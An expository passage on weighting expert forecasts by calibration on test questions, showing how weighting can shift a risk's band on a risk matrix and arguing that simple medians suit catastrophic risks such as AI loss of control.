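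For each question, the expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value.

The analyst then calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least as far from this pattern. An expert with a pattern of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have 6, 4, 4 and 6, which gives a score of roughly one in 700,000. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so experts can't earn a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful.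 Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Weighting experts by their scores on test questions can move a risk into a different band on the map. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an attack on the power grid at 2% and another puts it at 20%. With equal weights, the average is 11%. If the first expert did far better on the test questions and gets 90% of the weight, the average is 3.8%, which is one band lower on the British matrix.

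The method depends on test questions that resemble the real ones. Forecasts of next quarter's fraud losses are a reasonable test for an expert who will estimate fraud over two years, but a poor one for an expert estimating loss of control, which has no past cases and may depend on systems that don't exist yet. The tournament's results are consistent with this, since participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. Weighting participants by that accuracy would probably have changed the overall estimate of extinction risk very little.

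A simple median may give mapmakers much of the benefit of weighting forecasters by past accuracy, with less work. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. Weighting would make sense for fraud, outages and common cyber attacks, where results arrive every few months. For catastrophes, it would make sense to publish the median and the full spread of answers.
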